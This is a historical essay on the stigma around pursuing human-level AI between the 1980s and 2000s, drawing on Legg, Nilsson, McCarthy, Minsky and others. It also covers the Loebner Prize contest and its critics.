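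Markoff's phrase and Mackworth's describe different fears. A wild-eyed dreamer believes in something impossible, while an embarrassed researcher may only regret that his programs did not work. Investors seem to have worried mostly about failed products. In 2007 The Economist quoted Alex Castro as saying that both "voice recognition" and "artificial intelligence" put investors off because the phrases reminded them of systems that had not lived up to their promises. In 2006 the Pittsburgh Business Times had reported a belief that even "robotics" carried a stigma with investors. Neither speech recognition nor robotics implies a machine with general intelligence, so a company could suffer from this stigma without mentioning human-level AI.

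Many people kept the old name. In September 1997 MIT's AI laboratory held a briefing for senior managers, with speakers from Microsoft, Netscape, General Electric and Disney. The summary by the briefing's chairman, Winston, in *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence* listed "AI is back" as its first message. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig called their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, and it quickly became the standard undergraduate text. IBM branded its quiz-playing system Watson as AI in 2011. Individual groups probably decided whether to avoid the name according to whom they needed to impress, and a famous laboratory could keep it at little risk.

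### The AI effect

AI researchers also complained that people stopped calling a program AI once it worked, a pattern known as the "AI effect". A saying credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Boyd heard experts make this complaint in 2005, when search engines, fraud detection and robot vacuum cleaners all used techniques from AI research but few customers knew it. Rodney Brooks told him that AI was around people "every second of the day" without their noticing.

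Businesspeople had noticed the pattern much earlier. In 1983 William Janeway, an investment banker, told a colloquium at MIT that the pieces of AI worth financing might be the ones that "by definition no longer are Artificial Intelligence". The people Phillips spoke to in the late 1990s said much the same about their own industry, and she used their remark as the title of her thesis.

The effect makes a field look worse than it is. Suppose researchers begin with ten problems under the name AI and solve four of them in twenty years. If the four solutions then go by their own names, such as speech recognition or route planning, anyone who looks up AI will find six unsolved problems and no successes. Researchers who leave AI with a successful method and a new name for their work add to this impression.

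The complaint is partly a demand for credit, but reclassification can be reasonable. Many people had assumed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. The match showed that the assumption was wrong, so it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a test of intelligence. Boyd reports that at the AAAI meeting in 2005, Marvin Minsky counted Deep Blue among AI's "terrific achievements" but said that no program yet showed the resourcefulness of a two-year-old.

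The problems still called AI were largely the ones Minsky had in mind, such as common sense and the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations. They were also the problems closest to human-level AI. A researcher with a working speech recogniser could say she worked on speech recognition, while one who said only that she worked on artificial intelligence might seem to be claiming to work on human-level AI. Researchers who did mean human-level AI had no separate term for it until "AGI" began to spread after 2002.

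## What speaking of general intelligence could cost a career

If a researcher admitted to wanting a human-level machine, referees could reject their papers, funding agencies could turn down their proposals, departments could hire someone else, and colleagues could laugh at them. Supervisors could also steer interested students to another subject. Several well-known researchers remember the ridicule, and one complained in writing at the time about the funding agencies. The other penalties are plausible but much harder to document.

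### Shane Legg's thesis

The fullest case is that of Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg was working as a software engineer when he came to believe that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He took this seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003 at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland. By then he had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur who had once employed him.

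In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that his supervisor Marcus Hutter had devised. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it would need infinite computing power. Legg used the theory to define a measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's success in all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. This gave Legg a theoretical score for general intelligence, which DARPA's contests lacked. He could also prove theorems about superhuman machines without promising that anyone would build one soon.

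In the last chapter he dropped the mathematics. He called his title "deliberately provocative" and wrote that "among researchers the topic is almost taboo: it belongs in science fiction". He said researchers assured the public that the most intelligent computer in the world was perhaps as smart as an ant. He added that academics generally avoided the subject of truly intelligent machines and had frowned on any talk of building one after the failures of the 1980s.

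Legg wrote this two years before he founded DeepMind, when he had no success story to dramatise, so it is better evidence than most later accounts. His remark about the 1980s is second-hand, because he was a teenager when the expert-systems boom ended. He also wrote that most researchers remained very sceptical that truly intelligent machines would arrive in their lifetime. He thought the mood was improving, though, because major conferences had begun to hold workshops on human-level AI.

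Most of the earlier chapters drew on papers that Legg had already published, several of them with Hutter. The last chapter, on whether such machines are possible and whether building them is a good idea, had not appeared anywhere. We would expect this if Legg thought referees would accept the theorems and reject the discussion, but he doesn't say whether he ever submitted the chapter.

Legg later recalled leaving the term "AGI" out of the thesis because it was too controversial, but the term does appear there. In the preface he mentions a community interested in "so called artificial general intelligence (AGI)", and in the last chapter its small conferences. He may have meant that he never applied the label to his own work, which he called universal artificial intelligence. Even then, the label is unlikely to have worried him more than the aim did, since he titled the thesis *Machine Super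 Intelligence*.

The thesis did not visibly harm Legg's career. His examiners accepted it, it won a prize, and he took a postdoctoral position at University College London. But Hutter shared his interests, and so did one of the examiners, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked on related theories. Legg's experience is therefore weak evidence of what happened to students whose professors thought the subject belonged in science fiction.

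### DeepMind's first years

In London Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former games designer doing neuroscience research. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI. Ten years later Legg told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", and that even in 2010 the founders met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". Heaven quoted him in MIT Technology Review in 2025.

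The first of these memories agrees with the thesis, in which Legg had already placed such ideas "at the fringe". The second is harder to check, because he named no conference or person. It is also hard to interpret, because a new company with no results should expect some eye-rolling if it announces that it will build a machine as capable as a person, just as it should if it announces a cure for cancer. Goertzel, who regards DeepMind as the first mainstream company to talk about AGI, told Heaven that Legg and Hassabis talked about it only "now and then".

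Legg told TIME that when he interviewed job applicants, he often talked about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted, "because a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". People who apply to a company founded to build AGI are presumably friendlier to the idea than most of their colleagues, so if many of them were taken aback, it must have sounded very strange elsewhere. But Legg was giving them dates and dangers as well as a goal, and an applicant could think his dates absurd and still want to work on general intelligence. Legg considered comfort with such ideas an important quality in a candidate, so the usual penalty was reversed at DeepMind, where discomfort with the subject could count against someone.

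A much-repeated story about Hassabis is weaker evidence of stigma than it seems. Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine 1843, described him walking on stage in San Francisco in August 2010 and starting to say that he would talk about different approaches to building AGI. He stalled before the word "AGI", and Hodson's interpretation was that he had only just noticed he was announcing a huge ambition in public. But Hassabis was speaking at the Singularity Summit, a meeting for people interested in superhuman machines, so his audience was probably among the least likely to laugh at him.

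He had also already used the term freely, and explained how he meant to achieve general intelligence, in the Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview published two days before the talk. So he may have paused from stage fright or for effect. Hesitation in front of an ordinary AI conference would be better evidence of stigma.

### A dirty word and a workshop

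Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Heaven that AGI used to be a dirty word. He was a doctoral student in Toronto in the later 2000s, so he could have meant academia at that time, but Heaven gives no date or incident. The remark is useful mainly because it matches what Legg wrote in 2008.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told Heaven that he had thought it loony. But in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter to readers of his newsletter from about 2022, Ng wrote that he had always considered AGI one of the grandest challenges of our time, and that nearly 17 years earlier he had helped organise a workshop on building human-level AI at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems.

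This is almost certainly the 2005 workshop whose description is still on a Stanford University page. The organisers asked how researchers could get closer to human-level AI or, failing that, to a machine as intelligent as a dog or a mouse. They also asked whether the successful narrow techniques of the previous ten years could be combined to serve the field's original aim, and if not, where they fell short. They invited the respected researchers Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Tom Dietterich and Jitendra Malik. So in 2005 people could discuss the goal openly at one of the main machine-learning conferences, if they kept a sense of humour about it and made no forecast.

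Ng's two statements are compatible if he meant that the talk of imminent AGI was loony. He told Fortune (2015) that the excitement about superintelligence was overblown, and gave a technical reason for his disbelief. The successful systems of the day learned to map an input to an output from examples labeled with the right answers, and he considered this very narrow compared with the many ways people learn.

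In the newsletter, however, Ng also writes that hype from entrepreneurs and business titans made many respectable scientists shy away from talking about AGI. He compares the subject to cold fusion, where repeated disappointment meant that for a time "even responsible scientists risked their reputations by talking about it". This is stigma in the strict sense, because people who had promised nothing suffered for the promises of others. But Ng dates the hype to about a decade before he wrote, or roughly 2012, so he was explaining a later silence than the one Legg described. The memory of Herbert Simon's forecasts could have discouraged scientists in the same way earlier.

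### Referees, funders and employers

Hutter made the clearest complaint of the time about peer review. *Forget AI, All The Cool Kids Work on AGI Now* (2009), a blog post, repeats his explanation, first reported in an article by Goertzel, of why about 100 researchers had gathered at a small conference on AGI. Hutter said that the top AI conferences and journals favoured extensions of established techniques and had "a high entry barrier for creative and more speculative novel approaches". He had a stake in the matter, and he was describing a bias against speculative work in general, which would also affect unusual new methods for narrow tasks such as reading postal codes.

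Some researchers who wanted human-level AI agreed that the usual standards did not fit their work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*, a paper for a 2006 AAAI symposium, Cassimatis asked how a system made of unintelligent parts, such as neurons or transistors, can behave intelligently, and argued that solving this puzzle would take special standards and methods. A referee who applied the ordinary standards could therefore reject a paper on general intelligence without any prejudice against its aim, with the same effect on the author's career as a prejudiced rejection.

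The evidence on grants is mixed. In his thesis acknowledgements, Legg thanked the Swiss National Science Foundation for two grants and remarked that many funding agencies "are not willing to support such blue-sky research". The remark dates from the period, but Legg was in no position to have applied to many agencies himself, and the foundation he was thanking had funded him.

The American equivalent also paid for some open discussion of the goal. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a National Science Foundation award for a two-day workshop near Boston in July 2007, where about 35 experts were to draw up a research agenda for "Human Level AI". The award description sets ambitious requirements for such systems, which should be able to survive for long periods in a complex physical and social world, learn new tasks from being told how to do them, recognise the beliefs and intentions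 of others, and reflect on and improve all their own abilities. An applicant could evidently put the general goal in the title of a proposal and get money, at least for a meeting. But a two-day workshop costs a funding agency very little, and the award doesn't show that the agency would have paid a laboratory to pursue the agenda for five years.

The effect on hiring is poorly documented. Some junior people showed their interest in public. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists eleven academics among its respondents from the conference Hutter was explaining, including six doctoral students and four faculty members. Nobody appears to have tracked whether those six students found posts as easily as classmates with similar records who had stayed away.

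Advice to students is even harder to document, since supervisors give it in conversation and students who follow it have no rejection to complain about in print. It may have mattered more than the other penalties, because a student who takes up speech recognition at 23 on a professor's advice never writes the paper on general intelligence that a referee might have rejected.

The record is lopsided because its witnesses, Legg, Hassabis, Sutskever and Ng, all went on to found or lead famous laboratories. They describe embarrassment, but none of them names a job or a grant that he lost. DeepMind's founders also bypassed the academic gatekeepers, since one of their first big investors was Peter Thiel, who had already supported a nonprofit concerned with superhuman AI. People who needed a university post and had no such investor would be better witnesses to how the stigma affected careers.

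### Brains, games and robots

Hassabis spent years on work that sounded more conventional than AGI, first making video games and then taking a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In the 2010 interview, he said he had decided in 2005 to move from the narrow AI in his games to AGI, and chose neuroscience because "it would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". By his account, the doctorate was preparation for working on AGI rather than a disguise. He wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses, for instance to get from seeing an image to an abstract idea such as what a city is, and then write them for computers. He did not want to copy the brain neuron by neuron, and thought AGI by that method was at least 50 years away.

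The neuroscience was part of that scientific programme. It was also convenient, because a paper on memory in the human brain can go to a neuroscience journal, where the referees will judge the experiment and need not care that the author hopes to build a mind.

Sloman's 2004 proposal, *The Architecture of Brain and Mind*, combined the same elements. It set out one of the "Grand Challenges" that British computer scientists were then discussing, and its subtitle promised to integrate low-level brain processes with high-level cognitive behaviour "in a functioning robot". The vocabulary of brains and robots did little to hide the proposal's ambition from readers, but it placed the work in three established disciplines, which helps with funding whether or not anyone disapproves of the goal. Proving that such researchers were hiding something would require a draft or letter showing that they wrote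 "human-level AI" and then removed it.

### The separate trouble with neural networks

Many AI researchers in this period looked down on neural networks as a method, and many avoided human-level AI as a goal. People who recall the period easily confuse the two attitudes. Someone who trained neural networks in 2005 in the hope of eventually building a mind could meet resistance for either reason, and might not have known which.

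The organisers of the workshop, who included Ng, embraced the goal of human-level AI but doubted whether neural networks had much to do with it. They asked about the role "(if any)" of "more traditional methods such as logical AI and connectionist architectures", where "connectionist" is another word for neural networks. They did so even though LeCun, one of the best-known champions of neural networks, was among their speakers.

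Although Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had kept working on neural networks while the method was unpopular, according to Legg they both considered him "pretty crazy" for his forecast until they changed their minds in 2023. Legg's thesis owed little to neural networks, so the method's unpopularity cannot explain the taboo he complained of there.

Sutskever's recollection is harder to interpret. He spoke of the term AGI, but he was Hinton's student, so some of the coldness he remembers may have been directed at neural networks. For the same reason, a conference's rejection of a neural-network paper in 2005 is not evidence of a penalty for pursuing general intelligence unless the referees mentioned that goal.

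### How silence could spread

If researchers decide what they can safely say by listening to one another, a small penalty can keep many of them quiet. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people at a meeting are privately interested in human-level AI. Three will say so regardless of what others do, seven will speak only after hearing at least five others, and the remaining twenty only after hearing at least ten. Three people speak, nobody joins them, and everyone leaves thinking that 3% of the field shares the interest, when the true figure is 30%. If two of the seven lose their fear, five people speak and the other five of the seven follow. Those ten are enough to bring in the remaining twenty, even though nobody has changed their opinion of human-level AI.

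The best evidence from the time that anything like this happened comes from Goertzel, who helped run a workshop in May 2006 that brought together university and industry researchers and outspoken futurists. Goertzel (2007) reported that the gap between the two groups was surprisingly small, and that many of the academics had more interest in general and superhuman AI "than they commonly liked to admit within the academic context". He guessed that by then at least 50 people at a 2,000-person AI conference would be interested in talking about human-level intelligence. Five years earlier, he said, mainstream conferences had held no workshops on the subject.

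Goertzel rightly compared what the same people said in two settings. But academics who accept an invitation to a workshop on AGI are likely to be unusually interested in it, and Goertzel, who had spent years promoting the subject, had a strong motive to see them as allies. His 50 people may have been part of a much larger group, most of whom kept quiet, or they may have been nearly all there were. Legg's remark that most researchers were very sceptical fits the second possibility at least as well.

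The timing does not settle the question either. If hidden interest was common, a few respectable workshops could have led many people to speak openly once they saw that others shared it. But Legg credited the improving mood to better algorithms and much faster hardware, which would have changed some people's minds. Anonymous surveys from before and after the workshops began would help distinguish these explanations.

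Katja Grace of AI Impacts, an organisation that surveys AI researchers, told Heaven in 2025 that she had thought of superintelligence as something you "definitely shouldn't mention if you want to be taken seriously in public". Although she was unusually well placed to know what researchers privately believed, she took this rule for granted until she noticed the heads of technology companies talking about superintelligence publicly.

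## Senior researchers who kept human-level AI as the stated goal

Throughout these years, some of the best-known AI researchers ignored the norm of modesty. In presidential addresses, conference papers and magazine articles, they urged the field to aim for human-level AI, and several complained that their colleagues had stopped trying. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had directed work on the early mobile robot Shakey, argued repeatedly for this goal over more than twenty years.

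In 1983, as president of the AAAI, Nils Nilsson proposed a project to develop a "computer individual", a program with a continuing existence in time. Most AI programs of the time worked on one problem, gave an answer and stopped. Nilsson's program would need to remember what had happened to it and fit new knowledge together with old. He argued that the project would stimulate research. The proposal took little courage in 1983, when funding was plentiful, but Nilsson was still making similar ones after the AI winter.

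In *Eye on the Prize*, an article for AI Magazine, Nilsson (1995) described the same retreat that Brooks had complained of in 1991. He wrote that AI had set out to build programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, then shifted to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one limited area. He claimed that the field was beginning to move back towards general competence. The general programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. For example, a general office-assistant program might use a route-planning program with a map, but it would have to determine on its own that it needed a route.

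The following year the AAAI's national conference held a panel on challenge problems for the field. The moderator, Bart Selman of AT&T, wanted problems that researchers had a good chance of solving within five to ten years. In the panel's statement, *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (Selman, Brooks and colleagues, 1996), Nilsson asked for a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. It had to perform, or learn from instruction, any task that people might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and arms, and it had to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson contrasted this with robots that work just long enough for a demonstration and a video. He did not require the robot to climb ladders or wash windows, and he allowed it some lapses in common sense if it learned from them.

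Two other panellists also criticised the field's caution. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University titled his contribution "Think Big" and called for programs that keep learning throughout their lifetimes, using what they have already learned to select what to learn next. Brooks said researchers were trapped by funding sources to which they had to constantly justify themselves "by making incremental progress". All three spoke at the field's main American meeting, and the society printed their complaints in its proceedings.

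### The employment test

Nilsson gave his fullest statement in a 2005 AI Magazine article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He argued that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the work people do for pay. He therefore proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably.

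The test starts with a list of jobs. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) lists 22, chosen for a Stanford lecture from an American employment service's list of more than 1,500, including paralegal, proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. The tester then judges whether a machine could do all of each job to the standard an employer expects, and divides the number of passes by the number of jobs.

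Suppose a town has 100 paid workers: 45 shop assistants, 25 home health aides, 20 cleaners, 8 paralegals and 2 proofreaders. If machines can do everything the paralegals and proofreaders do, they score 40% when the test counts occupations (two of five) but 10% when it counts workers (10 of 100). Anyone who runs the test has to choose which to count. A machine that did nine-tenths of a cleaner's tasks wouldn't raise either score, because the town would still need its cleaners.

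*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of superhuman AI, ranks the test as harder than one in which a robot takes university classes like other students and earns a degree. The test also requires more than human-level AI in the usual sense, since a machine could do most intellectual work and still be unable to do physical jobs such as roofing. It has an advantage over the Turing test because employers already know how to judge whether someone is doing a job. But both tests are too slow to guide a researcher's daily work.

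A company could also raise the score by building a separate machine for every occupation, but Nilsson opposed this approach. If each special-purpose system took 20 person-years to build, covering 1,500 jobs would take 30,000 person-years, and every new occupation would require another system. He wanted researchers to build one general system with extensive basic abilities, including the ability to learn, and then teach it particular jobs, much as an employer trains a recruit. Nilsson acknowledged that the idea was old. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that programmers might build a childlike machine and educate it.

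### Nilsson's explanations for the retreat

Nilsson had announced a return to general programs in 1995, but it did not come quickly. One of his 2008 lecture slides reads "Little Work is Being Done Toward HLAI [human-level AI]. Why?" He gave two rather different answers elsewhere.

Nilsson's *Routes to the Summit*, which summarises a talk from around AI's fiftieth anniversary, compared the field to an expedition up an unconquered mountain. Researchers developed better tools, such as hidden Markov models, which proved so useful that many left the climb for "green valleys" in biology, business and defence. Schank had similarly complained in 1984 that more rewarding work was drawing researchers away. Nilsson thought those who remained were turning their attention back to the summit, though reaching it might take another fifty years or longer.

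His other answer, in his history of AI (Nilsson 2010), was that concern for respectability had had a stultifying effect on some researchers. He had heard them say that the field had earned its good name through solid progress and should not put it at risk. He thought this concern had pushed them towards building aids to human thought and away from mechanising human-level intelligence. The remarks he reported are close to a statement of the norm of modesty, but he did not name the people who made them, and their worry was about the field's reputation. They might have disapproved of colleagues who talked about human-level AI without ever voting against their grants.

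### McCarthy, Minsky and Brachman

John McCarthy, who named the field, presented *From Here to Human-Level AI* at a conference in 1996 and published a revised version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007. He thought slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI by leaving the hardest parts of the task to humans.

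McCarthy thought the hardest part was deciding which facts matter. The designer of a chess program can settle this in advance, since only the position and the rules count. But when a traveller's train is cancelled, any fact she knows could turn out to be relevant, because she might take a bus, borrow a car or ask to join her meeting by telephone. McCarthy wanted programs that could reason about such situations in formal logic. They would have to draw tentative conclusions, such as that a parked car will start, and withdraw them given new information, such as that the battery is flat.

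McCarthy refused to predict when human-level AI would arrive, because he thought it needed new ideas and nobody can say when those will come. His case therefore helps show whether researchers were penalized for stating the goal even when they made no rash forecast. He suffered no visible penalty, and a leading journal published his paper. But he had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 1971, and the same paper from an unknown author might have been received differently.

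In a lecture at Boston University in May 2003, reported by Wired News, Marvin Minsky said that AI had been "brain-dead" since the 1970s. He complained that researchers had neglected common-sense reasoning, that no computer could look around a room and describe it, and that graduate students were wasting years soldering and repairing small robots instead of making them smarter. Rodney Brooks, who then directed MIT's AI laboratory, suspected that Minsky meant him and replied that work on robots was driving advances in computer vision. Both men wanted machines with general intelligence but disagreed about how to build them.

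In his 2005 AAAI presidential address, published as *(AA)AI: More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Ronald Brachman complained that specialists had divided intelligence into components, and argued that the field needed to study how the components work together in whole systems. Unlike McCarthy and Minsky, he had recently had funding to direct at the problem. From 2002 to 2005 he ran DARPA's information processing office, which started a large programme to build an office assistant that learned from its user. DARPA still wanted annual figures, so the evaluators compared the assistant's performance with and without what it had learned. The agency under Anthony Tether was therefore willing to fund integrated systems if someone with Brachman's standing could find a way to score them.

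### Soar and Cyc

Two large programmes pursued general intelligence throughout the period. Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began one of them, Soar, in the early 1980s, and Nilsson traces its versions from 1982 to 2008. Its developers wanted it to handle the full range of tasks expected of an intelligent agent, from routine ones to extremely difficult, open-ended problems.

Soar approaches every task as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a desired one. Suppose a robot running Soar has to fetch a book from a locked room and cannot choose between looking for a key and asking the caretaker. Soar treats this choice as a new problem and works on it with the same methods, setting up further problems if it gets stuck again. If it finds that the caretaker has gone home, it chooses the key and stores the result as a rule. The next time it reaches a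 locked door in the evening, it can apply the rule without repeating the search.

Newell defended the larger aim in his 1987 lectures at Harvard, which became the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). He argued that psychologists had many small theories of separate abilities and should now try to explain all of these abilities with a single set of mechanisms. His main example was Soar, which gained a second audience among psychologists because they could value it as a model of human thought whatever they believed about AI. Newell's interest in psychology was sincere. He had wanted recognition as a psychologist since long before the AI winter, and he later wrote that his 1972 book with Herbert Simon was meant to show that "psychology was being done".

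Soar also had practical uses. One version played fighter pilots in simulated military training, and in 1998 Laird founded a company to build such systems. Customers could buy a simulated pilot without caring whether Soar would ever reach human-level intelligence.

Douglas Lenat took a different route to generality with Cyc, a project he started in 1984 after leaving Stanford for a research consortium in Texas. American computer companies had set up the consortium in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Lenat's staff wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand, in a logical language that a program could reason with. For example, they might enter the rule that people own nothing after they die. If a program then reads that a woman bought a house in 1970 and died in 1980, it can conclude that she did not own it in 1990. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to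 learn the rest by reading. By 2003, Cyc held more than a million hand-written rules, and a company that Lenat headed had taken over the work.

Other advocates of general intelligence disagreed about Cyc. Minsky praised Lenat in 2003 as the only researcher who had taken on the colossal task of building a common-sense system. On the 1996 panel, Mitchell called the project a good idea but warned that it might take millions of people, and proposed programs that would extract knowledge from the web instead. Nilsson said that in proposing an office robot he was not asking for another Cyc. A funder willing to support human-level AI would still have had to choose among plans whose proponents doubted one another.

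### Who could afford to say it

Nilsson, McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Brachman all served as president of the AAAI. McCarthy, Minsky and Newell had each won the Turing Award by 1975. Nilsson had chaired Stanford's computer science department and held an endowed professorship. Nobody could easily damage these researchers' careers, so we can't infer much about the risk to a doctoral student from the fact that they spoke freely.

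Even so, their prominence does not prove that juniors were afraid. Societies ask their presidents to give addresses, and magazines ask famous people for essays about the direction of the field. A 28-year-old who shared Nilsson's opinion would rarely have had the chance to publish it that way. Some junior researchers also did well in programmes aimed at general intelligence. Laird and Rosenbloom wrote their doctoral theses on aspects of Soar and became professors, though their supervisor, Newell, shared their aim, as Legg's did.

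The famous advocates may also have been saying aloud what everyone else wanted. Brooks (2018), in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, writes that all AI researchers were ultimately interested in full human intelligence, even when their results looked narrow. In his account, they chose simple test problems, such as simulated worlds of blocks, because they could make progress on them. This fits his 1991 complaint if researchers kept the goal but stopped talking about it. But Brooks was looking back over decades, in an essay meant to dispute newer groups' claim to AGI as their own, and he could not have known what thousands of colleagues wanted.

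Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had co-founded an expert-systems company, wrote in AI Magazine in 1997 that a field should be able to demonstrate incremental progress. He believed that many researchers and sponsors shared his values. Someone with these values could object to Nilsson's programme without finding its aim ridiculous.

### What they said about danger

Most of these appeals were about whether human-level AI was possible and how to build it. None of the contributions to the 1996 panel contained a warning about what a general machine might do. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft came closest when he asked how a system that acts over long periods should get its goals, and "Whose utility is being maximized?" He listed this among the technical difficulties of automated decision-making.

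In their better-known writings outside these appeals, four of the six discussed some kind of harm. Nilsson wrote about unemployment in 1984, and argued that people should welcome the end of toil if society could find another way to distribute income. McCarthy advised against giving robots humanlike emotions, partly because people would start to treat them as persons. Lenat worried about machines with too little general intelligence, and wanted a robot driver to understand the relative value of a child, a cat and a car bumper before it was allowed on the streets. Newell and Brachman are not known for writing about danger, though a full search of their papers might turn up examples.

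Only Minsky clearly described losing control of a capable machine. In a 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a science-fiction story by the mathematician Vernor Vinge, he warned that people who let a machine choose its own methods may discover too late that it has misinterpreted their goals. Ten years later, he wrote cheerfully in Scientific American that robots would inherit the earth as our children.

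Fear of stigma is a poor explanation for why the others wrote so little about losing control of AI, because they had already publicly stated human-level AI as their goal and kept their chairs and prizes. They may have thought the danger too remote to discuss, since they were still trying to get a program to handle a locked door or a cancelled train.

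## Why academics despised the Loebner Prize

From 1991 to 2019, the annual Loebner Prize contest rewarded the computer program that seemed most human in a typed conversation. It was the best-known public attempt to test machines for something like general intelligence, and many academics thought it harmed their field. Marvin Minsky, one of its fiercest critics, wanted human-level AI himself, so contempt for the prize did not always come from contempt for that goal.

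### The imitation game

Alan Turing proposed the test behind the contest in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to discuss and replaced it with a party game. In the game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from a judge who can't see them. Each tries to convince the judge that they are the woman. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Most readers have understood him to mean that the judge must tell a machine from a person, and this version became known as the Turing test.

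The judge may ask about anything, so a machine would need broad knowledge and reasoning ability to always answer as a person would. Turing thought passing was sufficient evidence of intelligence but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might still fail to sound human. He predicted that by 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast, but some later organisers treated fooling 30% of judges as the pass mark.

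### Boston, November 1991

Hugh Loebner had a doctorate in sociology and ran a company in New Jersey that made brass rails and disco floors. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, he recalls planning to write an AI program and realising that, if it could pass Turing's test, he would have nowhere to prove it. He also wanted machines to do all the work, and gave "total unemployment" as his ultimate goal for AI. He promised $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test and a small prize every year for the best entrant.

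The prize began with respectable support. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised it through the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. The planning committee included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Willard Quine and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and Allen Newell served as an adviser. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation paid about $80,000 towards the first contest.

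The committee knew that no program could pass the full test, so it made the test easier. Each program and each hidden human discussed a single topic, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and made sure none had special expertise in computer science. Each judge ranked all the hidden parties from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. The program with the best average rank won.

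According to The Computer Museum in Boston, which hosted the event, almost 300 people came to the final announcement, including 70 from the media. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that six programs competed against only two humans because the computers intended for two other people failed. The resulting delay also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

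On average, the judges ranked both humans above every program. But five of the ten judges classified the winning program as human. Two made the same mistake about a program that discussed relationship problems, and one about a program that posed as a seven-year-old. In total, the judges made eight mistakes in 60 judgments of programs, or about 13%.

The winner was PC Therapist, by Joseph Weintraub, a computer consultant from Queens. It used many of the same tricks as ELIZA, which Weizenbaum had written at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. PC Therapist often did this clumsily. When one judge typed that he couldn't say he understood the question, the program asked how he knew he couldn't say he understood the question, then repeated the rest of his sentence word for word.

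Weintraub's cleverest move was to declare "whimsical conversation" as his topic. This is a style rather than a topic, and it let judges mistake nonsense for whimsy. Shieber compared it to PARRY, an earlier program that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its transcripts could not tell it from real patients, whose answers were often irrelevant too. Weizenbaum had joked that a typewriter without a computer could simulate a patient who never responded.

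Three judges also mistook a human, Cynthia Clay, for a machine. She answered questions about Shakespeare, and at least one judge decided that no human would know so much about him. Some of these mistakes may have led to others, because the organisers had told the judges to expect at least two humans. Only two took part, so a judge who took Clay for a machine had to label a program human. Epstein replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

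### Bigger springs

Shieber accepted for the sake of argument that Turing's original test was sound, but he objected to the contest. He thought a technology prize worked only if it had a clear purpose and set a task just beyond what engineers could do. His model was the prize that the industrialist Henry Kremer offered in 1959 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a figure of eight. Hardly anyone was working on such aircraft, but the necessary science existed, and a team won in 1977.

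Shieber thought the Loebner Prize failed in its purpose because its restrictions removed what made Turing's test informative. If judges can't ask about whatever they like, a program can do well without much intelligence. The restrictions were also hard to apply. If the topic is Washington, a judge may surely ask whether the city has a zoo, but the referees disagreed about whether a question about marmosets in the zoo was still on topic. The ban on trickery also protected weak programs. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask PC Therapist, Weintraub made two suggestions, and both broke the rules.

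For the second condition, Shieber imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the wing within a year, so the next entrants build bigger springs, and 25 years later the chairman announces that flight has made little progress. Epstein had said much the same about AI in a speech after the Boston contest. Shieber argued that researchers had learned a good deal since ELIZA, but that this had not yet produced better conversation. At the second contest, in December 1992, the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again.

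The result of that contest supports Shieber's claim about incentives. His defence of AI research is harder to assess, because he could not say which work in 1994 would lead to a machine that can converse, just as nobody in 1492 could have said which studies would lead to the wing.

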